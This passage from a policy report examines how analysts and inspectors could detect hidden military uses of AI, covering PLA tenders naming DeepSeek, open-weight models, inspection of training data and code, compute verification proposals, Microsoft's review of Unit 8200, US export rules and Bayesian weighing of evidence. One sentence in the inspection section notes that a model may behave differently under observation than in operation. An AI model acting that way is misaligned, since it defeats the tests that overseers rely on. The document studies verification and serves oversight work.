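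Later records show that the interest continued. *The National Security Case for Limiting China's Access to Advanced U.S. Compute* (McFaul and Bresnick, April 2026) describes a March 2025 notice from a unit in Anhui province for a cyber range, a place to practise attacking and defending computer networks. The range had to work with DeepSeek and offer "intelligent attack" and "intelligent penetration". Two committees of the US House of Representatives described more notices in November 2026. According to IANS's *China's military sought DeepSeek for cyber drills* (2026), one dated 10 July also specified DeepSeek for a cyber range and used the same two phrases.

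The matching phrases could mean that two units wanted similar systems, that one copied the other's text, or that the first purchase fell through and the PLA advertised it again. Anyone counting cyber projects would need to compare the buyers, budgets and technical requirements to find out which.

### Using a model without its maker

A PLA tender that names DeepSeek is much stronger evidence about the PLA than about DeepSeek. As Luong (2026) explains in *Two Loops*, most Chinese AI laboratories publish their models' weights, the numbers a model learns in training. Anyone can download these and run the model on their own computers. By March 2026, developers had published more than 100,000 variants of Alibaba's Qwen models on Hugging Face, a website for sharing models, and Alibaba is very unlikely to have taken part in all of them.

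Much of the PLA's use seems to follow this pattern. Jamestown found that private companies, such as 100 Trust, had won most of the contracts to build tools with DeepSeek. In May 2026 the PLA asked for comments on a project that would run DeepSeek, Qwen and two other Chinese model families on an internal network with no internet connection. The companies that made the models would have no way of seeing what soldiers used the models for.

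American companies use the models in the same way. Airbnb told the House committees that it ran customised Qwen models on computers in the United States for customer support, and that it had not paid or signed a commercial agreement with any Chinese developer. An army could also run customised Qwen models without Alibaba's help.

A US State Department spokesperson told Reuters that DeepSeek "has willingly provided" support to China's military and intelligence operations. DeepSeek did not respond to Reuters' questions. In December 2025, Republican committee chairs in Congress cited the PLA's tenders in a letter urging the Pentagon to blacklist Chinese companies, according to Republic World (2025). The tenders alone do not support the State Department's claim, though the department may have secret intelligence that does. Better evidence would be a contract with DeepSeek itself, payment to it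 for technical support, a version of its model that it trained for a military customer, or a patent that its engineers shared with a PLA institute.

The House committees reported that people associated with a PLA cyber intelligence unit had visited the Beijing headquarters of Zhipu, another leading AI company, several times, most recently in August 2026. The committees had "moderate confidence" that this indicated a channel between the unit and the company, but did not say what the visitors discussed. The visitors might have wanted help with cyberattacks or been ordinary customers, since the PLA had already asked for Zhipu's models on an office network in October 2024. The committees were right to present the visits separately from the procurement notices, because the notices could all be accurate even if the visits were innocent.

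Publishing weights also makes it easier for an army to hide its use of a civilian model. The House Homeland Security Committee (2026) warns that someone can download a model, adapt it, rename it and build it into other products without disclosing its origin. The committee was worried about Chinese models in American products, but an army could also rename a civilian model and leave the original out of its procurement records.

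### The contracts nobody publishes

The CSET data contain no classified contracts, so they almost certainly understate how much military AI China buys, though by how much is largely guesswork. In an earlier study of contracts from 2020, CSET estimated that the PLA probably spent more than $1.6 billion a year on AI-related systems. The later study found $535.5 million over two years, about a sixth of that annual rate. Spending may not have fallen, because the lower figure adds up published values, while the higher one is an estimate that tries to account for spending outside the published contracts.

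Public contracts give a skewed picture of the PLA's suppliers. Probasco and colleagues note that the PLA publishes requests especially to attract companies that have not worked with it before. Historically, it bought most major weapons from state-owned companies without competition. A researcher who studies public tenders will therefore find many small commercial firms and few missiles, even if most of the money goes to missiles. The lack of major weapons among the 9,000 requests reflects how the PLA advertises and is weak evidence about whether it puts AI in its missiles.

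A company can also disappear from public records because it is doing well. McFaul and colleagues explain that firms bid for small public contracts partly because success can lead to contracts that the PLA offers only by invitation. A firm that wins five public contracts one year and none the next may have disappointed its customer, or it may have done well enough to be given secret work.

Openness also varies by subject. The requests about targets in space were shorter and less detailed than the others, even though space weapons are among the capabilities that most worry American planners. If officers write less about sensitive projects, an analyst who ranks projects by how much paperwork they produce will tend to put the most important ones near the bottom.

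Comparisons between countries have the same problem. If one country signs 1,000 military AI contracts and publishes 80 percent of them, while another signs 4,000 and publishes 10 percent, an analyst would find 800 contracts in the first and 400 in the second. The analyst might conclude that the first country was twice as active, when it had signed a quarter as many contracts. The United States announces a lot of its military AI work, so a Chinese researcher could overestimate its relative activity in the same way. An analyst can learn little from either country's public records about a third country that publishes nothing.

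Companies have an incentive to promote their products and tend to overstate what they can do. Landship, a Chinese firm that fits AI systems to military vehicles, claimed in a white paper promoting its services that its technology could rapidly identify targets in satellite images and coordinate with radars and aircraft. An analyst can use such a claim to decide what to look for next, but should not record it as a capability until someone other than the seller has tested the technology.

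Records can also disappear after an analyst has found them. The 9,000 requests are no longer online, and Probasco and colleagues did not cite individual documents, partly because of their sensitivity, though they invite readers to contact them with questions. Their choice is understandable, but other researchers cannot easily check a translation or read a quoted sentence in context. Depositing dated copies with a second institution would partly solve this, because that institution could confirm the quotations without publishing the files.

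According to Sun, Beijing has already restricted foreign access to company registries, court records and academic databases, and military procurement notices may be next. If that happens, analysts will find fewer contracts even if the PLA is buying as much as before. They should therefore record each month how many sources they can still reach as well as how many contracts they find. Publishing reports based on PLA notices may hasten the loss of access by giving officials more reason to remove the notices, but universities and suppliers cannot use unpublished findings to decide whom to work with.

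### Are open tenders evidence of disguise?

The PLA's procurement notices mostly do not disguise military AI projects as civilian ones. The PLA launched its procurement website in 2005 to promote "integrity, fairness and openness" and to reduce corruption, according to *PLA Procurement Website* (Lewis, 2005). The detailed requests it publishes, including one for a deepfake system, now also help it attract new suppliers.

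A notice on a Chinese-language website may be hard for foreigners to find or open, but that alone does not make it a disguise. A company could count on its foreign partners never reading it, and that would be a fair complaint about its candour. Still, failing to volunteer information is different from giving a false account. Calling every obscure notice a disguise would turn thousands of ordinary suppliers into suspects.

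Open records are more useful for exposing a lie told elsewhere. Suppose the imaginary livestock laboratory assured an American chip supplier that all its customers were farmers. An award notice naming the laboratory as a PLA contractor would show the assurance was false. Neither document would be suspicious by itself, so someone would have to compare them, and the supplier is often the only outsider who has the assurance.

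A well-run secret programme would keep the laboratory's name off award notices. Its traces would more likely come from people with their own reasons to publish. An engineer might patent a way to tell a tank from a tractor under camouflage netting, or a student who needs a paper to graduate might list a co-author from a military academy. The firm that labelled the images might advertise its experience with armoured vehicles. The laboratory's managers could prevent most of this by controlling what staff and suppliers publish. An analyst would then find a small agricultural company with few patents, much like thousands of real ones. The analyst would need access to the company's software to find out what it could recognise.

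## What inspectors could learn from the AI system itself

An inspector allowed into the imaginary livestock laboratory could examine the training data, the trained model, the surrounding code, the computers, the records of the product's users, the staff and the test sites. No treaty provides for such a visit, so the best guides are export licensing, researchers' proposals and what one large company found when it checked a military customer.

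### Training data and model behaviour

An inspector with only a day should probably start with the training data. Khlaaf, West and Whittaker (2024) argue in *Mind the Gap* that AI differs from other software much more in what it learns from data than in how it learns. SIPRI, a research institute in Stockholm, makes a similar point for exporters deciding whether they need a licence. Basic learning algorithms have so many uses that they reveal almost nothing about purpose, but how the data is selected and labelled increasingly reflects what the finished model is for. Many arms producers label their own data or pay somebody to do it. An inspector could ask for the labellers' instructions, because a guide to distinguishing two kinds of tank would be hard to justify for a civilian product such as one for cattle farms.

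A military category in the training data does not by itself show that a project is military. ImageNet, a collection of labelled pictures that researchers have used for more than a decade, has categories for tanks, missiles and warplanes, and thousands of harmless projects have trained on it. The inspector would want to know whether the laboratory added such categories itself and how many pictures it collected for them.

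Data inspection works less well for language models, because developers train them largely on unlabelled text. Khlaaf and colleagues point out that this text often includes personal information that companies gathered for advertising or search, and that intelligence agencies could use it for surveillance. An inspector could find the same information at a chatbot company with no military customers.

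The data may also be the most valuable thing a company owns, and the laboratory's pictures would show where its customers' farms are. Under managed access, the inspector might draw a random sample and view it on site.

The inspector could also test the model. A good general model will recognise a tank even if its developers never intended it to, so the inspector should compare its performance on military and civilian objects. Suppose a laboratory's model for farm use names the right type of armoured vehicle 94 percent of the time but mistakes a combine harvester for a tractor in one picture out of three. That gap would indicate that someone had put a lot of effort into making it recognise military vehicles.

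Such tests present two difficulties. Help Net Security's *Proving what a military AI model will do is the real problem* warns that a model may behave differently under observation than in operation, as some malicious software does. The company also has good reason to limit the number of questions, because outsiders can sometimes copy a model or recover part of its training data from its answers alone.

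### Code, computers, logs and people

The other things an inspector could examine vary a lot in how much they reveal about purpose.

| Object | What military work might leave there | What else could explain it | What access would expose |
|---|---|---|---|
| Code and interfaces | A connection to a weapon or a military command network | Crop sprayers and rescue drones also release things on command | Source code, including weaknesses an attacker could use |
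| Computing records | Jobs that match no declared product, or computers cut off from the rest of the company | Failed experiments, or a hospital customer that wants its data kept apart | How fast the company's research is moving |
| Usage logs | An account that uploads pictures of the same foreign airfield every morning | A journalist, or a firm that surveys runways | What all the other customers do with the product |
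| Staff | Engineers who cannot say who their customer is | An ordinary confidentiality agreement | Names that a rival employer or a foreign spy would like to have |
| Test sites | Mock armoured vehicles under netting, or marks from live firing | Rescue teams also practise on wrecks | How well the drones fly, and whatever else stands on the site |

For a general language model, usage logs are probably the best evidence available, but they are also the most intrusive to read. A company may have promised its customers not to look at what they type, and an inspector looking for one military user would have to read through many other people's private questions, such as those about their health or divorce. The inspector might start with how much and when each account uses the model, and ask to see content only where that pattern remains unexplained. The developer has no logs from customers who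 run the model on their own computers.

Interviews are inexpensive and work for any kind of AI. The inspector could interview engineers separately and ask routine questions, such as which mistakes customers complain about most. Engineers who really work on a cattle-counting system will have stories about it miscounting cows under trees. A rehearsed team could invent some, but it would also need matching invoices and error reports. Interviews can also produce false alarms, since a resentful former employee may exaggerate, and the informant Curveball showed that a liar can give convincing technical detail.

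### A model for farms and floods

Suppose the laboratory sells a vision model for farm and disaster surveys. The model runs on a small drone, counts animals and marks flooded roads on a map. The inspector has four questions.

The inspector could first learn which classes of object the laboratory has labelled. Cattle, fences, tractors, roofs and stranded people all fit the product. Suppose the inspector also finds six types of armoured vehicle, which make up 30 percent of the labelled pictures. The laboratory explains that a charity hired it to survey farmland after a war, where wrecked tanks block the fields. This explanation is quite plausible, and the inspector can check it. If it is true, the charity should exist and have paid the laboratory, and its pictures should mostly show wrecks and craters. The charity would also have little use for software that distinguishes one working tank from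 another.

Next, the inspector asks about sensors. Heat cameras find animals at night and survivors in rubble, infrared bands show which crops are sick, and radar can map a flood through cloud. Armies use all of these too, so a list of sensors is almost useless as evidence of military work. A sensor that doesn't match the laboratory's customers would be more informative. If the laboratory has adapted its model to an expensive radar that none of its farmers owns, the work is presumably meant for someone else.

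The inspector then asks how well the system performs under jamming. Satellite navigation signals are weak, and a farm drone can lose them beside a metal barn or under trees. Farmers near a war may also face deliberate jamming, so the ability to navigate home by camera is useful in a farm drone. The inspector would learn more from the test plan, which should include who asked for the tests, how strong the interference was and what the drone had to do when its signals failed. A requirement to land or fly home would be unremarkable, as it would be for a light show drone, but a requirement to keep approaching the vehicle it was watching would be suspicious.

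Finally, inspectors could look for links between the AI system and weapons control. In *AI Verification*, Mittelsteadt (2021) proposes a way to do this without reading all of a machine's software. A drone has subsystems such as navigation, communications and firing, and inspectors need to see only the few relevant to the rule they are checking. They read the code in these "verification zones" and trace where each command comes from. Everything else, including the operating system, can stay closed in "quarantine zones". If a command to fire could come from a closed zone, the inspectors assume that AI could have sent it.

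The open zone on the survey drone would contain anything that can drop, spray or fire. If the drone carries only a camera and produces a map for a person to read, this part of the visit will be short. If it has a release mechanism, supposedly for life jackets, the inspector can trace what triggers it and look for functions that dropping life jackets does not require, such as arming a fuse.

Mittelsteadt designed this method to answer a different question, whether AI controls something that everybody agrees is a weapon. It also covers only the machine the inspector examined. The laboratory could sell the same model the following week to a company that connects it to something else. To catch later changes to the software, Mittelsteadt suggests recording its cryptographic hash, a short code that is computed from the software and changes if anybody alters it.

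The four answers deserve very different weight. A requirement to pursue vehicles through jamming, or a fuse connection, would be hard to reconcile with any survey business. If the system had classes for armoured vehicles but no link to weapons, and the charity turned out not to exist, that would suggest reconnaissance, which is military work but not a weapon. If all four answers fitted farming, the inspector could say that the product they examined was probably a farm product, but would know little about any version the laboratory had not shown.

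### Two missiles and a neutron detector

Arms control inspectors have dealt with lookalikes before. The 1987 Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty banned American and Soviet ground-launched missiles with ranges between 500 and 5,500 kilometres. It covered the Soviet SS-20 but not the SS-25, which could reach another continent. Fujimoto and Benz (2026), in *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks*, call the two missiles "externally identical". Help Net Security writes only that they shared an identical first stage, which is the safer description because the SS-25 was larger. The resemblance was still a serious problem, because inspectors could not see which missile was inside a closed launch canister.

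The SS-20 missile carried three nuclear warheads and the SS-25 carried one. Nuclear warheads give off neutrons, which pass through a missile's casing, and three warheads produce a different pattern from one. Inspectors could therefore tell the missiles apart with a neutron detector, without opening the canister and with little disruption to the base.

This worked because the inspectors only had to distinguish between two known missiles, which had a physical difference they could measure. The neutrons came from the warheads, and neither missile could do its job without a warhead. Experts on both sides could also check the detector against an agreed standard.

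An AI model has no equivalent fixed signature, because the same file can serve both a farm and an army. Retraining a model for a military task changes its numerical weights, but there is no agreed description of what military weights look like. A hash, which identifies a file much as a serial number would, can show that two files are the same but not what either is for.

Fujimoto and Benz hope that AI researchers can develop better tools. One candidate is mechanistic interpretability, which tries to break a neural network down into parts that people can understand. Fujimoto and Benz think it cannot yet produce conclusive evidence that experts would generally accept. Their main concern is predicting whether a military model will do something dangerous. Even a perfect prediction would show the model's capability but not its owner's intent.

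Inspection can still work without a signature. *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (Baker, 2023) shows that nuclear inspectors have rarely relied on one measurement. They also count material, check the layout of buildings, install cameras and receive tips from intelligence agencies. By Baker's count, the strongest verification systems for nuclear treaties have had no known major failures. An earlier system, which concentrated on sites that governments had declared, repeatedly missed secret ones.

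The United States and the Soviet Union also told each other where their nuclear weapons bases were, which makes it harder to argue that no state would ever reveal the location of a data centre. All the strongest verification systems followed weaker ones. For example, inspectors visited medium-range missile sites before governments gave them access to long-range missiles. Baker concludes that governments could probably manage the main difficulties of checking large AI training runs if they prepared well. That preparation would include developing ways to inspect chips without exposing the data on them, because no acceptable method existed when Baker wrote.

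### What monitoring computing power can settle

In *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, Scher and Thiergart (2024) describe in more detail how such checks might work. They imagine that governments such as the United States and China have agreed to limit AI development because they fear a catastrophe, but suspect each other of cheating. They consider three goals.

The simplest check is to find out where the AI chips are. Inspectors could visit data centres, count the chips and install cameras to check that none leave. Future chips might report their rough location, which a verifier could check by timing their replies to servers in known places. Visits could begin as soon as governments allowed them, but chips that report their location would need better protection against tampering.

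A harder goal is to show that a known data centre is not carrying out a large training run. The operator would keep a register of what its chips did, and verifiers would check it, partly by repeating some of the declared jobs in a data centre that both sides trusted. The operator would then argue that the remaining unverified chip-hours were too few for a violation. Verifiers could also limit the connections between groups of chips. For example, a group of 128 chips might have fast links to one another but a very slow link to the outside. The group could still run a model that answers users' questions in text, but it could not efficiently join a much larger training run.

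The remaining goal is to make sure a test of a model is authentic. Governments might want to test each other's models without handing over the models or the test questions. After both sides approve a program's code, some chips can run it in a protected area that neither side can read. Verifiers would also confirm that the tested model was the one the developer trained or deployed.

These are serious proposals, but Scher and Thiergart acknowledge that most of the mechanisms need years of research, that a well-resourced state might evade the monitoring, and that inspectors might have to watch even fairly small data centres. They still think verification is likely to be feasible, because physical access can often make up for missing technology. Their conclusion depends on the assumption that governments badly want an agreement, which is a lot to assume about politics, though they state it plainly.

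Locating chips and ruling out large training runs would show verifiers how much training happens and where, but, as with Daley's imagined deal, not what a model is for. Suppose a data centre with 10,000 chips has 7.2 million chip-hours in a month, and verifiers confirm what happened in 99 percent of them. The other 72,000 hours would be far too few to train a leading model. But retraining a small vision model to recognise tanks might take 64 chips three days, or about 4,600 chip-hours, so the unconfirmed hours would be enough for 15 such jobs. Even a truthful register might list such a job only as "retraining, vision model".

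Khlaaf and colleagues made a related objection to a 2023 US executive order, since revoked, that required developers to report models trained with more than 10<sup>26</sup> operations. They argued that the threshold in effect exempted the models that armed forces were already using, and that a narrow model built for one military task can do that task better than a general one.

Scher and Thiergart were writing about catastrophic risks from the most advanced AI, not hidden military uses, but some of their less prominent ideas would help inspectors determine a system's purpose. Repeating a declared job would require its input data, and a verifier who could examine that data might notice the tanks. Protected testing could let the livestock laboratory put its model through an agreed test on farm and military vehicles without revealing the model. They also expect interviews and whistleblower programmes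 to be effective for checking many kinds of claim, including claims about how a developer works.

### Providers as observers

Companies that rent out computing power already hold some of the records that inspectors would need a treaty to see. But they can miss a great deal, even when they know the customer is military.

In early August 2025, The Guardian, +972 Magazine and Local Call reported that Unit 8200, an Israeli military surveillance agency, was using Microsoft's cloud computing service, Azure, allegedly to store recordings of phone calls from the mass surveillance of Palestinians in Gaza and the West Bank (Dawn, *Microsoft disables services to Israel defense unit after review*, 2025). Microsoft (2025) said that its standard terms of service prohibit this kind of use. On 15 August, it announced a formal review by the law firm Covington & Burling, with technical help from an independent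 consultancy.

An earlier review that year had "found no evidence to date" that the Israeli military had broken the terms or used Azure to target or harm people in Gaza, according to Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Microsoft launches investigation into alleged Israeli military surveillance using Azure*. After the August report, senior executives worried that some employees in Israel might have hidden what they knew when the first reviewers questioned them.

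On 25 September, Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, told employees in *Update on ongoing Microsoft review* that the company had "ceased and disabled a set of services" to a unit of Israel's defence ministry. The services included cloud storage and AI. The review had found evidence that supported parts of the press reports, according to Capacity's *Microsoft cuts cloud and AI services to Israeli military unit* (2025). For the review, Microsoft relied on its own business records and correspondence and did not open the customer's files.

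A provider can therefore learn enough to act from records it already holds, without reading anyone's data. This is encouraging for inspection design, because business records expose much less than content does. But journalists with their own sources had to tell Microsoft what to look for. The earlier review had found no violation, so a provider's clean result is reliable only if it asks the right questions and staff answer them candidly.

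In May 2026 the general manager of Microsoft Israel, Alon Haimovich, announced his departure. The inquiry had examined whether employees there had fully informed the company's leaders, according to Daily Sabah's *Microsoft Israel chief to step down over military surveillance ties*. Microsoft completed the inquiry in June, said that its "factual findings remain the same", and promised to change how it oversees employees who hold security clearances from foreign governments, according to Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Microsoft announces it will expand human rights governance and accountability measures* (2026). That change is sensible, because an employee whose clearance forbids discussing a customer's work cannot easily report it to headquarters. Arab News' *Microsoft to tighten human rights controls* (2026) adds that the company planned tougher checks before signing contracts.

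Microsoft knew it was serving the Israeli military when it sold services to Unit 8200, and the dispute was about whether one use broke the contract. A military customer using a civilian front company would be harder to catch, because the provider would have less reason to look and journalists might never hear of it. Cutting off a customer also has limited effect when other providers sell similar services. Intelligence sources said that the unit planned to move its data to Amazon's cloud, according to Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Microsoft terminates IDF's access to technology used to operate mass surveillance system*. Neither Amazon nor the Israeli military responded to a request for comment. If the data did move, Microsoft could also no longer see what the unit did next.

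### What the American rule requires providers to know

Microsoft acted on its own terms of service. Since November 2026, American law has required some suppliers and data centres to find out more about their customers. For years before that, a Chinese company that could not buy an advanced American chip could legally use one in another country over the internet. The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) had concluded in 2009 that export rules did not cover renting out computing power, and it confirmed this in 2014, according to *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026), an alert from the law firm Wiley.

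In mid-November, BIS (2026) announced a rule to close this gap, and the rule took effect on 19 November. Anyone who exports, re-exports or transfers advanced AI chips needs a licence if they have "knowledge" that the chips will go into a data centre that provides significant computing power to certain foreign companies. The rule covers companies with headquarters, or an ultimate parent company, in Macau or a country under an American arms embargo. More than 20 countries are under such an embargo, including China.

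"Significant" means more than 12,000,000 units of total processing performance, a measure that combines a chip's speed with the length of the numbers it handles. An Nvidia H100, a leading chip from 2022, scores a little under 16,000, so about 760 of them reach the threshold. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) explains that data centres linked together to share work count as one. The rule also covers changes of use, so an operator that bought its chips to serve local banks may need a licence if it later rents enough of them to a Chinese company. Operators that were already serving such customers have 90 days to get a licence.

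In American export law, knowledge includes being aware that something is highly probable, and an official can infer knowledge if a company deliberately avoids finding out. Suppliers and operators therefore have to ask about their customers. Johnson (2026), in *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad*, quotes the rule as requiring "robust due diligence" on customers, including their direct and indirect ownership. A customer registered in Singapore might belong to a holding company elsewhere that belongs to a firm in Shanghai, and the operator has to trace the whole chain of ownership. It also has to add up how much computing power it provides.

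Whether the main test applies does not depend on what the customer is computing. A Chinese online shop and a Chinese missile designer with 1,000 H100s each would be over the threshold. A missile designer with 100 might be under it, if its data centre had few other customers of this kind. The rule may still slow military work by making computing power harder to get, but the information it produces is about ownership and quantity.

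An American rule from January 2026 comes closer to addressing what chips are used for. It covers licences to export certain chips, including Nvidia's H200, to China and Macau. Applicants must confirm that the chips will not go to restricted military or weapons-related uses, according to ArentFox Schiff's *BIS Relaxes Export License Review for H200 Chips to China and Macau*. They must also describe how the buyer will prevent restricted users from reaching the chips remotely. The text in the Federal Register (2026) requires a list of remote users in eight places, including China, Russia and Iran. An investigator could compare that list with the PLA's published contract awards, but if a customer lies to the data centre about its work, the exporter's statement will also be wrong.

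Neither rule would have exposed what Microsoft found. Israel is not under an American arms embargo, and the customer's identity was already known. The review depended on what the unit was doing with the service.

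## How much evidence is enough

Most evidence of hidden military work leaves some doubt. Anyone responding to it has to estimate how likely the suspicion is to be right, then decide whether that is likely enough to justify acting. Bayes' rule, a formula for updating a probability on new evidence, helps with the estimate. The decision also depends on how much harm would come from acting on a false suspicion or ignoring a correct one.

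### What a sign is worth

Suppose a country has 100 drone firms and 5 of them run disguised programmes. All the numbers in this example are invented. An analyst who picks a firm at random has a 5 percent chance of picking one that runs a disguised programme. This 5 percent is the base rate. In odds, it is 5 to 95, or 1 to 19.

The analyst then finds that one of the firm's engineers has written a paper with a military researcher. Such co-authors appear at 80 percent of the firms with disguised programmes and at 30 percent of the rest. Dividing 80 by 30 gives about 2.7. This is the likelihood ratio, which measures how strongly the sign favours a disguised programme. To apply Bayes' rule, the analyst multiplies the old odds by this ratio:

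new odds = old odds × (chance of the sign at a disguised programme ÷ chance of the sign at any other firm)

The result is 1/19 × 80/30, or about 0.14. Odds of 0.14 to 1 correspond to a probability of 12 percent.

Counting firms gives the same answer. Four of the five disguised programmes have a military co-author, but so do 28 or 29 of the other 95 firms. The firm the analyst has found is therefore one of about 32 with a military co-author, and 4 of those are disguised programmes. The two percentages are easy to confuse, since 80 percent of disguised programmes have a military co-author, but 12 percent of firms with a military co-author are disguised programmes.

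Next, the analyst learns that the firm keeps testing a drone for which it has no civilian customer. Sixty percent of the disguised programmes do this, compared with only 2 percent of the other firms, so the likelihood ratio is 30. Multiplying the odds of 0.14 by 30 gives about 4.2 to 1, or a probability of 81 percent. The tests are much better evidence than the co-author, mainly because innocent firms rarely run them. They are a diagnostic sign, even though 40 percent of the disguised programmes do not run them.

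A firm that expects analysts to look for such tests can hide them, perhaps by inventing a customer. Suppose concealment cuts the share of disguised programmes that show this sign from 60 percent to 10 percent. The likelihood ratio falls to 5, and the same finding now gives only a 41 percent probability that the programme is disguised. Most disguised programmes would now hide their tests, so a firm that tests openly is more likely than before to be an innocent one with an unusual business plan.

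Concealment also makes a failed search less informative. If the analyst looks for the tests and does not find them, the probability falls from 12 percent to about 5 percent under the original figures, but only to about 11 percent with concealment. An analyst who suspects deception should take less comfort from finding nothing. But finding nothing can never raise the probability if disguised programmes show the sign more often than other firms do. American analysts assessing Iraq mistakenly treated finding nothing as evidence of a hidden programme.

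### Where the numbers come from

Nobody knows how many real drone firms run disguised programmes, and the result depends heavily on that number. If only 1 of the 100 firms did, the two signs together would raise the probability to 45 percent instead of 81 percent. If 20 did, they would raise it to 95 percent.

Past suspicions about biological weapons are a partial guide. Paxton (2024), in *Disincentivizing Bioweapons*, cites a study of the 44 countries that others had suspected of pursuing these weapons since 1915. Of these, 23 had or probably had a programme at some point, 3 only considered one and 18 probably never had one. Roughly half of the suspicions were right. But that figure already reflects the evidence that made others suspicious, so an analyst who started from 50 percent and then added that evidence would count it twice. The list also leaves out any programme that nobody suspected.

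The likelihood ratios are uncertain too. If 4 percent of innocent firms, rather than 2 percent, test drones without a customer, the final probability drops from 81 to 68 percent. An analyst who had checked 50 ordinary firms and found one such case could not tell which figure was right. Repeating the calculation with several plausible numbers is better than reporting "81 percent" as if somebody had measured it. Even rough numbers are useful, because to choose them the analyst has to estimate how often innocent firms show the same sign.

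### Why the signs must be independent

Multiplying the two ratios is valid only if the signs are independent within each group of firms. Among firms with disguised programmes, those with a military co-author must be no more or less likely than the others to test without a customer, and the same must hold among innocent firms.

The two signs could easily be linked among innocent firms. For example, the military co-authors might work at an academy that owns a test range and lets their civilian partners experiment there. About 2 of the 95 innocent firms test without a customer. If both have a co-author at the academy, they are among the 32 or so firms the analyst was already looking at. If the signs are still independent among the disguised programmes, an average of 2.4 disguised programmes show both signs, against 1.9 innocent firms. A firm showing both signs then has a 56 percent probability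 of being a disguised programme, although each sign is as common as before.

Counting one fact twice is a more extreme version of this error. If a research paper and a press release name the same co-author, an analyst who treated them as separate signs would multiply the odds by 2.7 twice and get 27 percent instead of 12 percent. Analysts made a similar mistake when they treated several reports from the informant Curveball as if they came from separate sources. Analysts can catch many such cases by asking where each piece of information came from.

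### Analysis of competing hypotheses

Analysts can also go wrong by considering only one explanation and collecting evidence that fits it. Richards Heuer, who spent much of his career at the CIA, developed a method to prevent this called analysis of competing hypotheses, which he described in his 1999 book *Psychology of Intelligence Analysis*. The analyst first lists all the reasonable explanations, ideally with colleagues who disagree, and then lists the evidence, including things that should have turned up but did not. The analyst then builds a table to check whether each piece of evidence fits each explanation.

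For the invented drone firm, part of the table might look like this:

| Evidence | Disguised programme | Start-up looking for its first customer | University project using a military test range |
|---|---|---|---|
| A military co-author | Fits | Fits | Fits |
| Tests with no civilian customer | Fits | Fits | Fits |
| Nobody at the firm has tried to sell the drone | Fits | Does not fit | Fits |
| The team published its full test results | Does not fit | Fits | Fits |

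The analyst reads across the rows and sets aside evidence that fits every explanation, since it cannot help choose between them. The analyst then favours the explanation with the least evidence against it, rather than the one with the most evidence for it. In this table, that is the university project. Next, the analyst checks whether the conclusion depends on one or two items that could be wrong or planted. Publication, for example, would be weak evidence if the firm had released results from a different drone. The analyst also states what future evidence would change the conclusion.

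The method makes analysts write down alternatives they might have ignored, but it can also lead them to discard good evidence. Tests without a customer fit all three explanations above, so an analyst who applies the method strictly would set them aside. But if only 2 percent of innocent firms run such tests, the tests are the best evidence the analyst has. The table can't show this because it records only whether evidence fits each explanation. It also omits base rates, so an analyst may settle on a rare explanation just because nothing contradicts it.

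Experiments have given the method modest support at best. *Confirmation Bias in Complex Analyses* (Lehner, Adelman and colleagues, 2008) found that it reduced people's tendency to favour evidence for what they already believed, but only among participants with no professional experience of analysis. *Boosting Intelligence Analysts' Judgment Accuracy* (Mandel, Karvetski and Dhami, 2018) compared working analysts who had just been trained in the method with colleagues who had not. The trained group was better at judging which information was useful, but its probability estimates were slightly less accurate. In 2019, a team that included some of the same researchers reported that trained analysts had skipped some of the steps.

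These were small studies of short tasks, so they do not rule out benefits in a long investigation with several people arguing over the same table. Mandel and colleagues got better results by adjusting each analyst's probabilities to add up to 100 percent and then averaging the estimates of several analysts, which cut the average error by 61 percent. An agency could, at almost no cost, do the same with its estimates for a suspicious drone firm.

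### When to act

An analyst who thinks a suspicion is 41 percent likely to be right has not yet said whether anyone should do something about it. Let *p* be the probability that the programme is real, *F* the cost of a false alarm and *M* the cost of a miss. If a government acts, it makes a mistake only when the firm is innocent, so the expected cost is (1 − *p*) × *F*. If it does nothing, it makes a mistake only when the programme is real, and the expected cost is *p* × *M*. Acting is the better choice when

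(1 − *p*) × *F* < *p* × *M*

Adding *p* × *F* to both sides gives *F* < *p* × (*F* + *M*), and so

*p* > *F* ÷ (*F* + *M*)

If a false alarm does 1 unit of harm and a miss does 4, the threshold is 1 ÷ 5, or 20 percent. Only the ratio matters, so harms of 10 and 40 give the same threshold. A government that weighs the harms this way would leave the drone firm alone at a 12 percent probability of guilt but act at 41 percent, even though the firm would probably be innocent. At 20 percent, it would act against four innocent firms for every guilty one and consider this just worthwhile.

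Different responses have different downsides. The figures below are again invented. In each row, a miss means failing to take that step against a real programme.

| Response | Cost of a false alarm | Cost of a miss | Act above |
|---|---|---|---|
| Request for information | 1 | 24 | 4 percent |
| Refusal of an export licence | 1 | 4 | 20 percent |
| Public accusation | 3 | 1 | 75 percent |
| Military strike | 49 | 1 | 98 percent |

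An innocent firm can answer a letter in an afternoon, so a government needs very little evidence to send one. The military co-author alone would be enough. Refusing an export licence loses the exporter a sale and delays the customer, but the government can reverse a refusal, whereas it may never get exported chips back. A public accusation is harder to undo, and it may ruin an innocent firm, expose a source and make the next accusation less believable. The two signs at the drone firm would justify an accusation if they make hidden military work 81 percent likely, but not if disguised firms usually hide their tests, which lowers the probability to 41 percent.

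A mistaken strike can kill innocent people, as the strike on the Al-Shifa factory killed a guard. In the last row, a miss does little harm because a government that holds back can usually keep watching, refuse licences or strike later. To get from 81 percent to 98 percent, the analyst would need another independent sign that is about 12 times as likely to appear at a disguised programme as elsewhere.

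The threshold would be much lower if an attack were about to happen and no other response could stop it. A leader who thought a miss would be 99 times as harmful as a mistaken strike would act on a 1 percent probability that the threat was real. The formula can justify almost any action if someone assumes a miss would be harmful enough, so officials should have to defend their estimates of harm as carefully as their evidence. The formula also assumes that acting on a real programme solves the problem. A letter to a guilty firm could do more harm than saying nothing if it prompted the firm to destroy its records.

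### Two facts about Xiaomi

Governments seldom publish how much evidence they require, but American court cases partly show the standard for one kind of public accusation. Congress requires the Pentagon to list "Chinese military companies" that operate in the United States. Courts review whether the Pentagon followed the law, had enough evidence and explained its reasoning, rather than deciding for themselves whether a company belongs on the list.

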